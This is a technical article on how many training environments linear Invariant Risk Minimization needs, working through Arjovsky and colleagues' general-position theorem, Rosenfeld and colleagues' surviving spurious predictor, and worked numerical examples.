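# How many training environments linear invariance learning needs

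## Environments, spurious features and the invariance objective

Invariance-based machine-learning methods train a predictor on data from several sources and keep only the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The hope is that such a predictor will also work on data from a new source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known of these methods (IRM). Its motivating example is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a neural network can classify nearly every training photo correctly from the colour of the ground, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. If the photos come from two countries, with grass behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other, the link between grass and cows is strong in both but differs between them,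 which is a reason to distrust it.

The same problem arises in AI alignment when two goals earn the same reward throughout training and the learner adopts the unintended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that trained on levels where a coin was always in the same spot. After researchers moved the coin, the agent kept heading for that spot.

For linear models, one can prove when invariance learning works, which depends largely on the number of training environments.

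An environment is one of several labelled data sources that share the mechanism linking certain features to the label but differ in other parts of their distribution. $E$ is the number of training environments. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of data from ten countries, with the country known for every data point, and economic data divided into consecutive blocks of time. Two random halves of one dataset add little as separate environments, because both follow the same distribution. The common practice of shuffling data works against invariance learning. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this discards information about what stays stable from writer to writer.

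Invariant features, of dimension $d_c$, have the same relation to the label in every environment, while spurious features, of dimension $d_s$, have a relation to the label that changes between environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) uses "environmental" instead of "spurious" because a feature that the label causes is genuinely correlated with it. That objection is reasonable, but "spurious" is still the common term.

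Papers also differ in how much must stay the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues require only the average label, given the features, to match. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the whole conditional distribution of the label to match, and Rosenfeld and colleagues fix the joint distribution of the label and invariant features.

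### One cause, one effect, two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues open with an example small enough to work by hand. The task is to predict a number $Y$ from two inputs:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal N(0,1).$$

$X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, equal to $Y$ plus a little noise. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

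Regress $Y$ on $X_1$ alone. The covariance of the two is $\sigma^2$ and the variance of $X_1$ is $\sigma^2$, so the coefficient is 1 whatever $\sigma^2$ happens to be. With $X_2$ alone the covariance is $2\sigma^2$ and the variance $2\sigma^2+1$, which gives a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$. With both inputs the coefficients are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. In numbers:

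| Inputs | Coefficients at $\sigma^2=10$ | Coefficients at $\sigma^2=20$ | Mean squared error (10; 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10; 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95; 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91; 0.95 |
| none (always predict 0) | – | – | 20; 40 |

Of the three regressions, only the one on $X_1$ has the same coefficients in both environments. Its squared error is more than ten times that of the other two, so anyone choosing by training error would reject it.

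Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the default in machine learning, pools the data from all environments and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss, or risk. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, it picks $\hat Y = \tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor that also works in other environments, including one where somebody has set $X_2$ to a million. There the ERM predictor outputs roughly 937,500, although $Y$ is rarely more than 20 from zero, while $\hat Y = X_1$ does as well as before.

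Reweighting the environments doesn't fix ERM, because the coefficient on $X_2$ stays between 0.909 and 0.952 for any choice of weights. Minimizing the error in the worst training environment doesn't help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the environments' risks, so it has the same defect.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents invariant causal prediction, the forerunner of IRM. The method tests subsets of the measured variables for whether a regression on them leaves the same residual distribution in every environment, and keeps the variables common to all subsets that pass. It assumes that the invariant features are themselves measured variables, and it fails on the example above, where no subset passes because the noise variance of $Y$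 doubles between environments.

### The constraint, and what satisfies it

IRM splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$ and a final classifier $w$, which is called a classifier even when the task is regression. $\Phi$, a matrix in the linear case, maps the $d$-dimensional observation to new features, and $w$ turns those into a prediction. The rank $r$ of $\Phi$ is the number of independent directions of the observation that $\Phi$ preserves. In the example, a $\Phi$ that keeps $X_1$ and drops $X_2$ has rank 1, one that keeps both has rank 2, and one that drops both has rank 0. Real observations rarely have causes and effects in separate columns, so the general linear setting of Arjovsky and colleagues allows a scrambled mixture of the two kinds of features, which $\Phi$ then has to unscramble. A $\Phi$ that retained exactly the invariant features would have rank $d_c$.

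Write $R^e$ for the risk in environment $e$. The IRM problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e=1}^{E} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The constraint requires the same $w$ to be the best final classifier in each environment. A $\Phi$ that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies it, because $w=1$ is best in both environments. Keeping only $X_2$ violates it, because the best $w$ is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. Keeping both inputs violates it for the same reason.

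A predictor is feasible if it satisfies the constraint on the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this an "invariant predictor" across those environments, but it is safer to reserve "invariant" for the stronger property of having a final classifier that is optimal in every environment that could occur, including ones absent from training. The theory of environment counts is about the gap between feasibility, which training data can establish, and invariance, which is the goal.

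For linear predictors there is a neat test of feasibility. Multiply out $\Phi$ and $w$ into a single coefficient vector $v=\Phi^\top w$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for convex differentiable risks, $v$ is feasible if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

Under this condition, multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not lower the risk in any environment. This is surprisingly weak, since it only requires the predictions to be the right size in each environment and does not involve causes or effects. Each environment contributes one equation.

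With squared error, the equation for the two-input example works out to

$$\sigma^2\left(v_1^2+2v_1v_2+2v_2^2-v_1-2v_2\right)+v_2^2=0.$$

For the environment with $\sigma^2=10$ alone, the solutions form an ellipse in the $(v_1,v_2)$ plane, and almost every point on it puts weight on the spurious $X_2$. The ordinary regression on both inputs also lies on the ellipse, because the gradient vanishes at the minimum of the risk. IRM with a single environment is therefore equivalent to ERM.

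Adding the environment with $\sigma^2=20$ means the same equation must hold for two values of $\sigma^2$, which is possible only if the bracket and $v_2$ are both zero. That leaves $v_1^2=v_1$, so only two points of the ellipse remain: $(1,0)$, which is the regression on the cause, and $(0,0)$.

The invariance constraint also accepts a representation that discards everything. If $\Phi$ outputs zero for every input, all linear classifiers on top of it make the same predictions, so each of them is optimal in every environment. No number of environments can rule this out, but the full IRM problem does because it also minimizes the total training risk, which is 30 for $\hat Y=X_1$ and 60 for the predictor that always outputs zero. Because the constraint alone would accept an empty set of features, Rosenfeld and colleagues define the optimal invariant predictor as the best predictor that uses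 all the invariant features and no spurious ones.

IRM selects the feasible predictor with the lowest training risk, and spurious features lower training risk. This is harmless if the constraint excludes every predictor that uses those features. But IRM will fail to select the optimal invariant predictor if a predictor that uses spurious features remains feasible and has lower training risk.

### The practical version

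The IRM problem is hard to solve as it stands, because every constraint contains a minimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore also propose IRMv1, which fixes the final classifier at the number 1, lets $\Phi$ be the entire predictor, and swaps the constraint for a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

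The gradient measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ changes as one scales the predictions. For linear predictors it equals $v^\top\nabla R^e(v)$, so the penalty is zero exactly when $v$ is feasible. A larger weight $\lambda$ penalizes constraint violations more heavily, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity the solutions approach those of the constrained problem with a linear final classifier.

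At finite $\lambda$, the solutions to the penalized and exactly constrained problems can be quite far apart. With $\lambda=100$ in the example, the invariant rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has a total risk of 30 and no penalty, so it scores 30. The predictor $0.7X_1+0.5X_2$ has a total risk of 9.2 and a penalty of 10, so it scores 19.2 and beats the invariant rule, even though the exact constraint excludes it. Most results about the number of environments needed concern the exact constraint, so they don't automatically apply when a practitioner uses a moderate $\lambda$.

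Restricting $w$ to be linear can also weaken the invariance constraint. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that every predictor that is feasible with an unrestricted final classifier remains feasible with a linear one, and that in some problems other predictors become feasible too.

### Unlimited data, limited environments

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's four authors, concedes that the evidence for its superiority over ERM was limited. He calls the problem "doubly underspecified" because training covers only some of the possible environments and only finitely many examples from each.

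Most of the theory on environment counts works in the population setting, where every training environment has unlimited data. The risks $R^e$ are then exact, and only the number and placement of the environments can cause problems. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this setting to study the objective itself, without sampling effects. The assumption is a strong one, because it means that variances of 10 and 10.01 would single out the same two points as variances of 10 and 20, even though nobody could distinguish environments with variances of 10 and 10.01 using any ordinary amount of data.

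If we grant this, the remaining question is how many training environments are needed before every feasible predictor is invariant. The two-input example needed two, which is both the dimension $d$ of the observation and one more than the number of spurious dimensions, $d_s$. The example therefore can't show which quantity determines the number of environments needed. The two requirements would differ greatly for images, which have a vast number of pixels and perhaps far fewer spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues gave a sufficient condition that grows with $d$, while Rosenfeld and colleagues tied the threshold to $d_s$ and proved that with $d_s$ or fewer environments, a predictor that uses spurious features can remain feasible.

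The number of environments needed also depends on how they differ. Zhou and colleagues argue that the diversity of the environments matters more than how many there are. The example supports this in the extreme case, since adding a second environment with $\sigma^2=10$ would raise $E$ to two but leave the whole ellipse feasible.

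## The general-position condition in the original analysis

The environment count that grows with $d$ comes from a theorem about regression. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that in every environment $e$

$$Y^e=\gamma^\top Z_1^e+\epsilon^e,\qquad X^e=S\,(Z_1^e,Z_2^e).$$

$Z_1$ holds the $d_c$ invariant features and $Z_2$ the $d_s$ spurious ones. The vector $\gamma$ is the same in all environments, and the noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. $Z_2$ may depend on $Z_1$ and the noise in any way, so it can contain effects of the label. The matrix $S$ mixes $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ into a $d$-dimensional vector $X$, and the learner sees only $X$. Some matrix $\tilde S$ must recover $Z_1$ from $X$. The coefficient vector $v^\star=\tilde S^\top\gamma$ then predicts the label from the invariant features alone, and IRM should find this vector.

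The earlier theorem for invariant causal prediction assumed Gaussian data, a linear causal model of the measured variables and particular kinds of intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues don't require Gaussian data, a causal graph or any particular kind of intervention, but they do impose a condition on how the environments differ.

### The condition

Two quantities describe an environment. The matrix $\Sigma_e=\mathbb E[X^eX^{e\top}]$ contains the second moments and is the covariance matrix if the data have mean zero. The vector $c_e=\mathbb E[X^e\epsilon^e]$ measures how the observation correlates with the noise in the label. Invariant features contribute nothing to $c_e$ because they are independent of the noise, so a non-zero $c_e$ comes from spurious features, and ERM exploits this correlation.

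Assumption 8 of the paper defines linear general position. The training environments lie in linear general position of degree $r$ if

$$E>d-r+\frac dr\qquad\text{and}\qquad \dim\operatorname{span}\big\{\Sigma_e x-c_e\big\}_{e=1}^{E}>d-r\ \text{ for every non-zero } x\in\mathbb R^d.$$

The number $r$ will turn out to be the rank of the representation $\Phi$. The vector $x$ is best read as an error in the coefficients, $x=v-v^\star$, for a learner that uses $v$ where it should use $v^\star$. For a given error, each environment yields one vector

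$$q_e=\Sigma_e x-c_e,$$

which under squared error is half the gradient of the risk $R^e$ at $v$. The span of these vectors is the set of all their weighted sums, and its dimension is the number of independent directions among them. So the condition requires that at every wrong predictor, the gradients from the different environments point in more than $d-r$ independent directions.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) describes the assumption as merely requiring that the environments not be collinear. This understates the condition when $r$ is small, because at $r=1$ the vectors $q_e$ must span the whole $d$-dimensional space for every one of the infinitely many $x$. The paper also shows that the condition does not depend on scale. Dividing both $\Sigma_e$ and $c_e$ by a constant shortens $q_e$ without changing its direction, so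 the span stays the same. For the same reason, the condition does not measure how close the environments are to being collinear.

### The proof

By Theorem 9, if a representation $\Phi$ has rank $r$, the final classifier $w$ is optimal in every training environment, and those environments are in linear general position of degree $r$, then the predictor is invariant across all environments.

Since $\tilde SX=Z_1$, the label is $Y=v^{\star\top}X+\epsilon$, and therefore $\mathbb E[X^eY^e]=\Sigma_e v^\star+c_e$. The classifier $w$ is the least-squares optimum on the features $\Phi X$ in environment $e$ exactly when it satisfies the normal equations

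$$\Phi\,\Sigma_e\,\Phi^\top w=\Phi\,\mathbb E[X^eY^e].$$

Write $v=\Phi^\top w$, substitute the expression for $\mathbb E[X^eY^e]$ and move everything to one side:

$$\Phi\big(\Sigma_e(v-v^\star)-c_e\big)=\Phi\,q_e=0.$$

So each training environment's vector $q_e$ lies in the kernel of $\Phi$, the set of directions that $\Phi$ sends to zero. Since $\Phi$ is a $d\times d$ matrix of rank $r$, its kernel has dimension $d-r$. Suppose that $v\neq v^\star$. Then $x=v-v^\star$ is non-zero, so by general position the $q_e$ span more than $d-r$ dimensions. This contradicts the fact that they all lie in the kernel, so $v=v^\star$.

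Strictly, this settles the complete predictor $v$. The representation $\Phi$ may still pass on a spurious feature to which $w$ gives no weight.

The argument uses only the span condition, not the inequality $E>d-r+d/r$. The span condition requires at least $d-r+1$ environments, since fewer vectors can't span that many dimensions. The inequality matters for whether one can expect the span condition to hold.

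### Where the number comes from

Theorem 10 shows that, for any fixed vectors $c_e$ and enough environments, the set of matrix collections $(\Sigma_1,\dots,\Sigma_E)$ that violate general position has measure zero. If all the entries of these matrices are drawn from a continuous distribution, they therefore violate the condition with probability zero.

The proof counts dimensions. Stack the $q_e$ as the rows of an $E\times d$ matrix $G(x)$. The condition fails if some non-zero $x$ gives $G(x)$ a rank of $d-r$ or less. Matrices of low rank are scarce: those of rank exactly $k$ have codimension $(E-k)(d-k)$, meaning that a matrix has to satisfy that many independent equations to be one of them. For $k=d-r$ this comes to $r(E-d+r)$ equations. The adversary, so to speak, has the $d$ coordinates of $x$ to play with. If there are more equations than coordinates,

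$$r(E-d+r)>d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E>d-r+\frac dr,$$

then for typical $\Sigma_e$ no $x$ solves them all, just as two lines drawn at random in three-dimensional space miss each other. Lower ranks impose even more equations. The word "typical" needs some justification, and Arjovsky and colleagues supply it by showing that changes in $\Sigma_e$ can push $q_e$ in any direction. For a non-zero $x$ and any target vector, there is a symmetric matrix that maps one to the other.

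So $d-r$ environments fill the kernel, and the extra $d/r$ are the price of ruling out every $x$ at once. The inequality has to be strict, because with equality the count allows isolated solutions. Theorem 9 in the paper is worded with "at least" $d-r+d/r$ environments, but its premise of general position already includes the strict version. For an observation with $d=20$ dimensions the requirements are:

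| Rank $r$ of $\Phi$ | $d-r$ | $d/r$ | Environments needed | Dimensions the $q_e$ must span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 29 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| 19 | 1 | 1.05 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Higher rank needs fewer environments because a representation that keeps more of the observation has a smaller kernel, which leaves a smaller space for the vectors $q_e$ to lie in. The normal equations also show this, since a representation of rank $r$ has to satisfy $r$ independent equations per environment, so a single environment constrains a high-rank representation much more than a low-rank one. Arjovsky and colleagues find this encouraging because representations of higher rank destroy less information.

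### Which rank applies

The table settles the matter only if one knows the rank of $\Phi$. The theorem takes the rank as given, but IRM searches over representations of every rank. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that no result ties the rank of $\Phi$ to the objective, so the theory motivates IRM but guarantees nothing about its solution. In the slides for their paper, they call the result "more of a motivation than a justification".

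Another problem is that the predictor doesn't determine the rank, since any feasible $v$ can come from a representation of rank 1, as in IRMv1. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a given $\Phi$ can produce the feasible predictor $v$ if and only if the kernel of $\Phi$ is perpendicular to $v$ and contains the gradients at $v$ from all environments. The highest rank of a representation that produces $v$ is therefore $d$ minus the number of linearly independent gradients at $v$. General position of degree 10 excludes wrong predictors whose highest rank is 10 or more. Those with a lower highest rank can remain feasible, and nothing in the objective penalizes them. Excluding every wrong predictor with this theorem requires general position of degree 1, which takes 40 environments when $d=20$.

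Forty environments are more than necessary, though. Degree 1 requires the gradients at every wrong $v$ to span all 20 dimensions, but $v$ is infeasible if even one gradient is not perpendicular to it. This weaker requirement gives one equation in $d$ unknowns per environment. By the method of Theorem 10, for almost all choices of the $\Sigma_e$, $d+1=21$ environments leave only $v^\star$ and the predictor that always outputs zero. This calculation is not in the paper.

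The bottom rows of the table are less useful than they look. At $v^\star$ itself the error $x$ is zero and $q_e=-c_e$, so a representation that produces $v^\star$ must have every $c_e$ in its kernel. If the $c_e$ span all $d_s$ spurious directions, the rank of such a representation is at most $d-d_s$. With ten invariant and ten spurious features, this rules out every row with $r>10$, so the theorem applies only with at least 13 environments. At $r=20$ the kernel contains only the zero vector, which forces $c_e=0$ in every environment. There is then no spurious correlation to remove, and ERM would find $v^\star$ from a single environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues also evaluate the condition at the ideal rank $d_c$ and find that even there it is stricter than $E>d_s$, which they prove sufficient in their own classification model.

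Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) avoid the choice of rank in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* by analysing IRM with a single-output representation. They assume a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the $q_e$, which implies general position of degree 1. They also analyse labels that depend on the invariant features through a polynomial of degree $p$, for which the number of environments has to grow like $d^p$.

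### When the condition fails

General position is sufficient for IRM to work, but Arjovsky and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary. In their two-input example, two environments were enough, even though the condition requires four. The representation that keeps only the cause $X_1$ has rank 1 in $d=2$ dimensions, so the condition says the number of environments must exceed $2-1+2=3$.

Adding environments wouldn't make the condition true either. Take $x=(1,0)$, the error of someone who predicts $2X_1$ instead of $X_1$. The first column of $\Sigma_e$ is $(\sigma^2,\sigma^2)$ and $c_e=(0,\sigma^2)$, so

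$$q_e=(\sigma^2,\sigma^2)-(0,\sigma^2)=(\sigma^2,0).$$

The vectors from all environments lie on the same line, whatever their values of $\sigma^2$, but degree 1 requires them to span two dimensions. The predictor $2X_1$ is still infeasible, because its coefficient vector $(2,0)$ is not perpendicular to $(\sigma^2,0)$.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 10, which concerns the space of all collections of covariance matrices. A symmetric $20\times20$ matrix has 210 free entries, and "measure zero" assumes that all of them can vary separately in each environment. In the two-input example, a single number, $\sigma^2$, determines the whole matrix. The collections that arise this way have measure zero in the full space, so a property that holds outside a set of measure zero can fail for all of them. Real environments often differ in only a few respects (the camera, the hospital, the season), so this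 case is not unusual.

Images are another structured family. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that if the observation has many more dimensions than there are underlying features, $\Phi$ has comparatively low rank and the theorem needs a number of environments proportional to $d$. Suppose that $S$ maps ten features linearly to 1,000 pixels. For a representation of rank 10, the theorem needs more than $990+100$ environments, or at least 1,091, but no number of environments can satisfy its condition. All observations lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, as do $\Sigma_e x$ and $c_e$, so the $q_e$ span at most ten dimensions, and the condition requires more than 990. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the original analysis has no lower bound, so it does not establish what IRM does when its condition fails.

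### The 20-dimensional experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on an enlarged version of the two-input example, with ten causes of the label and ten effects. A number $e$ identifies each environment, and the three training environments had $e=0.2$, $2$ and $5$. Three binary choices produced eight setups:

- The learner saw the causes and effects directly, or saw them after an orthogonal matrix had scrambled them.
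- There was no hidden variable, or a ten-dimensional hidden variable influenced the causes, the label and the effects.
- The noise in the label had variance $e^2$ and the noise in the effects had variance 1, or the other way round.

They drew 1,000 samples from the training environments and compared IRMv1 with ERM and with invariant causal prediction. They chose the penalty weight $\lambda$ for IRMv1 by cross-validation on the environment with $e=5$, and scored each method by the squared error of its coefficients on the causes and the size of its coefficients on the effects, which should be zero.

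In their results, IRM estimated both sets of coefficients most accurately in all eight setups, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. Invariant causal prediction was too conservative and rejected most variables as causes, so its errors were small for the effects and large for the causes.

The theorem doesn't apply to the four setups with a hidden variable, so their results don't confirm it. In these setups, the hidden variable influences both the causes and the label, so the noise is no longer independent of $Z_1$. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately included them as a form of misspecification. They argue that IRM should tolerate mild violations because its loss changes smoothly with the covariances.

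The four setups without a hidden variable have a different problem, which a calculation that the paper doesn't make brings out. The noise variances in the label and the effects are 1 or $e^2$, and in the paper's sample code for a smaller version of the problem the causes have variance $e^2$. If every source of randomness has a variance that is either constant or proportional to $e^2$, then all second moments have the same form:

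$$\Sigma_e=A+e^2B,\qquad c_e=a+e^2b,$$

where $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are the same in every environment. It follows that

$$q_e=(Ax-a)+e^2(Bx-b).$$

Every $q_e$ is a linear combination of the same two vectors, so the $q_e$ span at most two dimensions, however many environments there are.

With $d=20$, two dimensions are too few for any degree up to 18. Degree 19 requires two dimensions for every non-zero $x$. This also fails, because for almost any number $t$, the equation $(A-tB)x=a-tb$ has a solution, which makes the two vectors parallel. That leaves degree 20, which covers problems with nothing to remove, so the theorem can't explain why IRM did well here.

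Part of the explanation is in the feasibility equation itself. Consider the setups in which the label noise has variance $e^2$ and the effects have noise of variance 1. Let the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ hold the weights on the causes and on the effects. The condition $v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0$ then has the same shape as in the two-input example,

$$e^2\cdot Q(v_1,v_2)+\|v_2\|^2=0,$$

where $Q$ is a quadratic expression that doesn't depend on $e$. As before, two different values of $e^2$ force $\|v_2\|^2=0$. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is, so two environments remove all ten effects at once. Among the predictors that remain, the regression on the causes has the lowest risk, and IRM selects it. The usual count of one degree of freedom per environment misses this entirely.

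The reversed setups are more problematic. In a simple version, there are ten causes of variance $e^2$ and ten intermediate quantities, each equal to one cause plus noise of variance 1. The label is the sum of the intermediate quantities, and each effect is one intermediate quantity plus noise of variance $e^2$. Suppose a predictor has weight 1 on the first effect, $-0.113$ on the first cause and $0.887$ on each of the other nine causes. The expected square of its output and the expected product of its output with the label are both $8.873\,e^2+1$, so scaling it up or down would not lower its risk. The predictor is therefore feasible for every value of $e$, and no number of environments from this family can exclude it.

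Its risk is $1.127\,e^2+9$, against 10 for the regression on the causes. In the three environments of the experiment it loses, with a total of 59.7 against 30, so here the risk term rather than the constraint protects IRM from it. If all the training environments had $e$ below about 0.94, the spurious predictor would have the lower risk in each of them, and collecting more such environments would not help. (The experiment itself used Gaussian weights, so these figures illustrate the family and don't reconstruct the published runs.)

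Later tests of IRMv1 in linear problems were less favourable than this one. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) used three small problems, each in a plain and a scrambled version, with five invariant and five spurious dimensions, and varied the number of environments from two to ten. IRMv1 came close to an oracle on the first problem and did well on the third, but plain ERM beat it on the second. With the default settings, IRMv1 succeeded only on the first problem. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (2021) found in a controlled linear study that IRMv1 can generalize worse to new environments than ERM and has problems with scaling. Both papers concern the penalized objective, so their results are evidence against the practical method more than against the theorem.

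### The remark that the theorem is pessimistic

Arjovsky and colleagues call Theorem 9 pessimistic because, they say, the number of environments scales linearly with the number of parameters in $\Phi$. This overstates the problem a little, since $\Phi$ has $d^2$ entries and the required number of environments never exceeds $2d$. Still, they observe that two environments are often enough in their experiments. They suspect that in such problems the average label given $\Phi(X)$ cannot match in two different environments unless $\Phi$ has isolated the invariant features.

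*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, repeats the theorem and the complaint, and proves the suspicion correct for one family of problems. In these problems, a binary label has a discrete cause and a binary effect. The learner observes neither directly, and its input is an unknown invertible function of the two. The effect disagrees with the label at a rate that depends on the environment. Two environments suffice for almost every pair of rates. Any representation that passes the invariance test then discards the effect, and the one with the lowest error recovers the cause exactly.

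The proof doesn't need linear features, but it requires the final classifier to be optimal among all classifiers, which is a stricter test than the linear one. The thesis suggests that stricter tests like this should make it possible to discard spurious features with fewer environments. It also matters that this family has only one spurious feature, so two environments already outnumber the spurious dimensions.

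## The spurious predictor that survives when environments are too few

Rosenfeld and colleagues analyzed IRM in a classification model simple enough to solve exactly. For $E\le d_s$ environments with linearly independent spurious means, they construct a feasible predictor that uses spurious features and has lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM can't pick the optimal invariant one.

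### The linear-Gaussian model

In the model, the label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Hidden features then follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means for the two labels:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The vector $z_c$ holds the $d_c$ invariant features and $z_e$ the $d_s$ spurious ones. The quantities $\eta$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while the spurious mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ vary. The learner observes $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, where $f$ is linear and injective, meaning that different hidden features give different observations. Any weighted sum of the hidden features is then also a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, so we can work with the hidden features directly, and the dimension $d$ of $x$ does not affect the argument.

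For complex data, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect $E<d_c\ll d_s$.

One fact about Gaussians does most of the work. Suppose a feature has mean $ym$ and variance $v$. The log-odds of the label (the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities) are then $2m/v$ times the feature, plus a constant $\beta_0=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ for the class frequencies. For the invariant features, this gives the optimal invariant predictor:

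$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid z_c)}{P(y=-1\mid z_c)}=\frac{2}{\sigma_c^2}\,\mu_c^\top z_c+\beta_0 .$$

The best coefficients for the spurious features are $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. These generally change with the environment, so a representation that keeps all the spurious features violates the IRM constraint.

### Building the predictor

A representation can pass on a single weighted sum of the spurious features instead. Theorem 5.1 of the paper has two parts, and the second part rests on this idea. If $E\le d_s$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, there is a feasible linear representation $\Phi(x)=Az_c+Bz_e$ in which $B$ has rank $d_s+1-E$. With its best classifier, this representation has strictly lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor, both in logistic loss and in error rate. (The first part covers $E>d_s$, where under mild conditions no such predictor is feasible.)

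Take a vector $p$ of length 1 and consider the feature $p^\top z_e$. Its mean is $y\,p^\top\mu_e$ and its variance is $\sigma_e^2$, so its best coefficient is $2p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. This is the same in every environment if

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\qquad\text{for every training environment } e$$

with one fixed number $\tilde\mu$. The best coefficient is then $2\tilde\mu$ everywhere. The invariant and spurious features are independent given the label, so adding $p^\top z_e$ to $z_c$ doesn't change the best coefficients on $z_c$. The same classifier is therefore optimal in all the training environments, and the predictor is feasible.

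Lemma C.1 proves that such a unit vector $p$ exists. To construct it, we first find a vector $q$ of any length with $\mu_e^\top q=\sigma_e^2$ in every environment. These are $E$ linear equations in $d_s$ unknowns, which always have a solution when the means are linearly independent. Dividing $q$ by its length gives $p=q/\|q\|$ and $\tilde\mu=1/\|q\|$. If $E<d_s$, there are infinitely many solutions. The shortest lies in the span of the means and gives the largest $\tilde\mu$, which makes the spurious feature as predictive as possible.

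The reason for the rank is in Lemma C.2. When $E<d_s$, there are $d_s-E$ directions perpendicular to all the spurious means. Features along these directions are pure noise in the training environments and their best coefficient is zero, so $\Phi$ can include them without violating the constraint. Adding $p$ gives $d_s+1-E$ directions. The rank therefore overstates how much the predictor uses the spurious features, since only $p$ gets any weight. A $B$ containing only noise directions leaves the risk unchanged, although Rosenfeld and colleagues state in their slides that any representation with $B\neq0$ has lower risk.

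With one environment, $p$ points along that environment's spurious mean, and the construction gives the best possible classifier for that environment. This is expected, because IRM is equivalent to ERM when there is only one environment.

The new classifier has lower risk because it makes the best use of both $z_c$ and $p^\top z_e$, while the optimal invariant predictor ignores $p^\top z_e$. Ignoring an informative feature always increases the logistic loss, but it increases the error rate only if the feature sometimes changes the predicted label. That happens here because a Gaussian feature can take arbitrarily large values.

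For balanced classes ($\eta=\tfrac12$) the error rates have a simple form. Call a feature's mean divided by its standard deviation its strength. The invariant features together have strength $\rho_c=\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$, and the surviving spurious feature has strength $\rho_e=\sigma_e\tilde\mu$. If $F$ is the standard normal distribution function, the error rates are

$$F(-\rho_c)\ \text{(invariant)},\qquad F(-\rho_e)\ \text{(spurious)},\qquad F\!\left(-\sqrt{\rho_c^2+\rho_e^2}\right)\ \text{(both)}.$$

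### An example with two environments

Suppose there is one invariant feature with mean 1 and two spurious features, $u_1$ and $u_2$. All variances are 1 and the classes are balanced. The spurious features have means $(2,1)$ in one training environment and $(2,-1)$ in the other.

The best coefficient on $u_2$ is 2 in the first environment and $-2$ in the second, so the constraint excludes a predictor that adds $u_2$ to the invariant feature. But the best coefficient on $u_1$ is 4 in both, so a predictor that adds $u_1$ survives. It has $p=(1,0)$, $\tilde\mu=2$ and log-odds $2z_c+4u_1$. The table gives its error rates in training and in two new environments, one where $u_1$ is unrelated to the label and one where the relation is reversed.

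| Predictor | Log-odds | Training error | Error at spurious mean $(0,0)$ | Error at spurious mean $(-2,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant only | $2z_c$ | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Spurious only | $4u_1$ | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% |
| Both | $2z_c+4u_1$ | 1.3% | 32.7% | 91.0% |

The combined predictor has a higher error rate than the invariant one once the mean of $u_1$ falls from 2 to below about 0.62, even if the correlation doesn't reverse.

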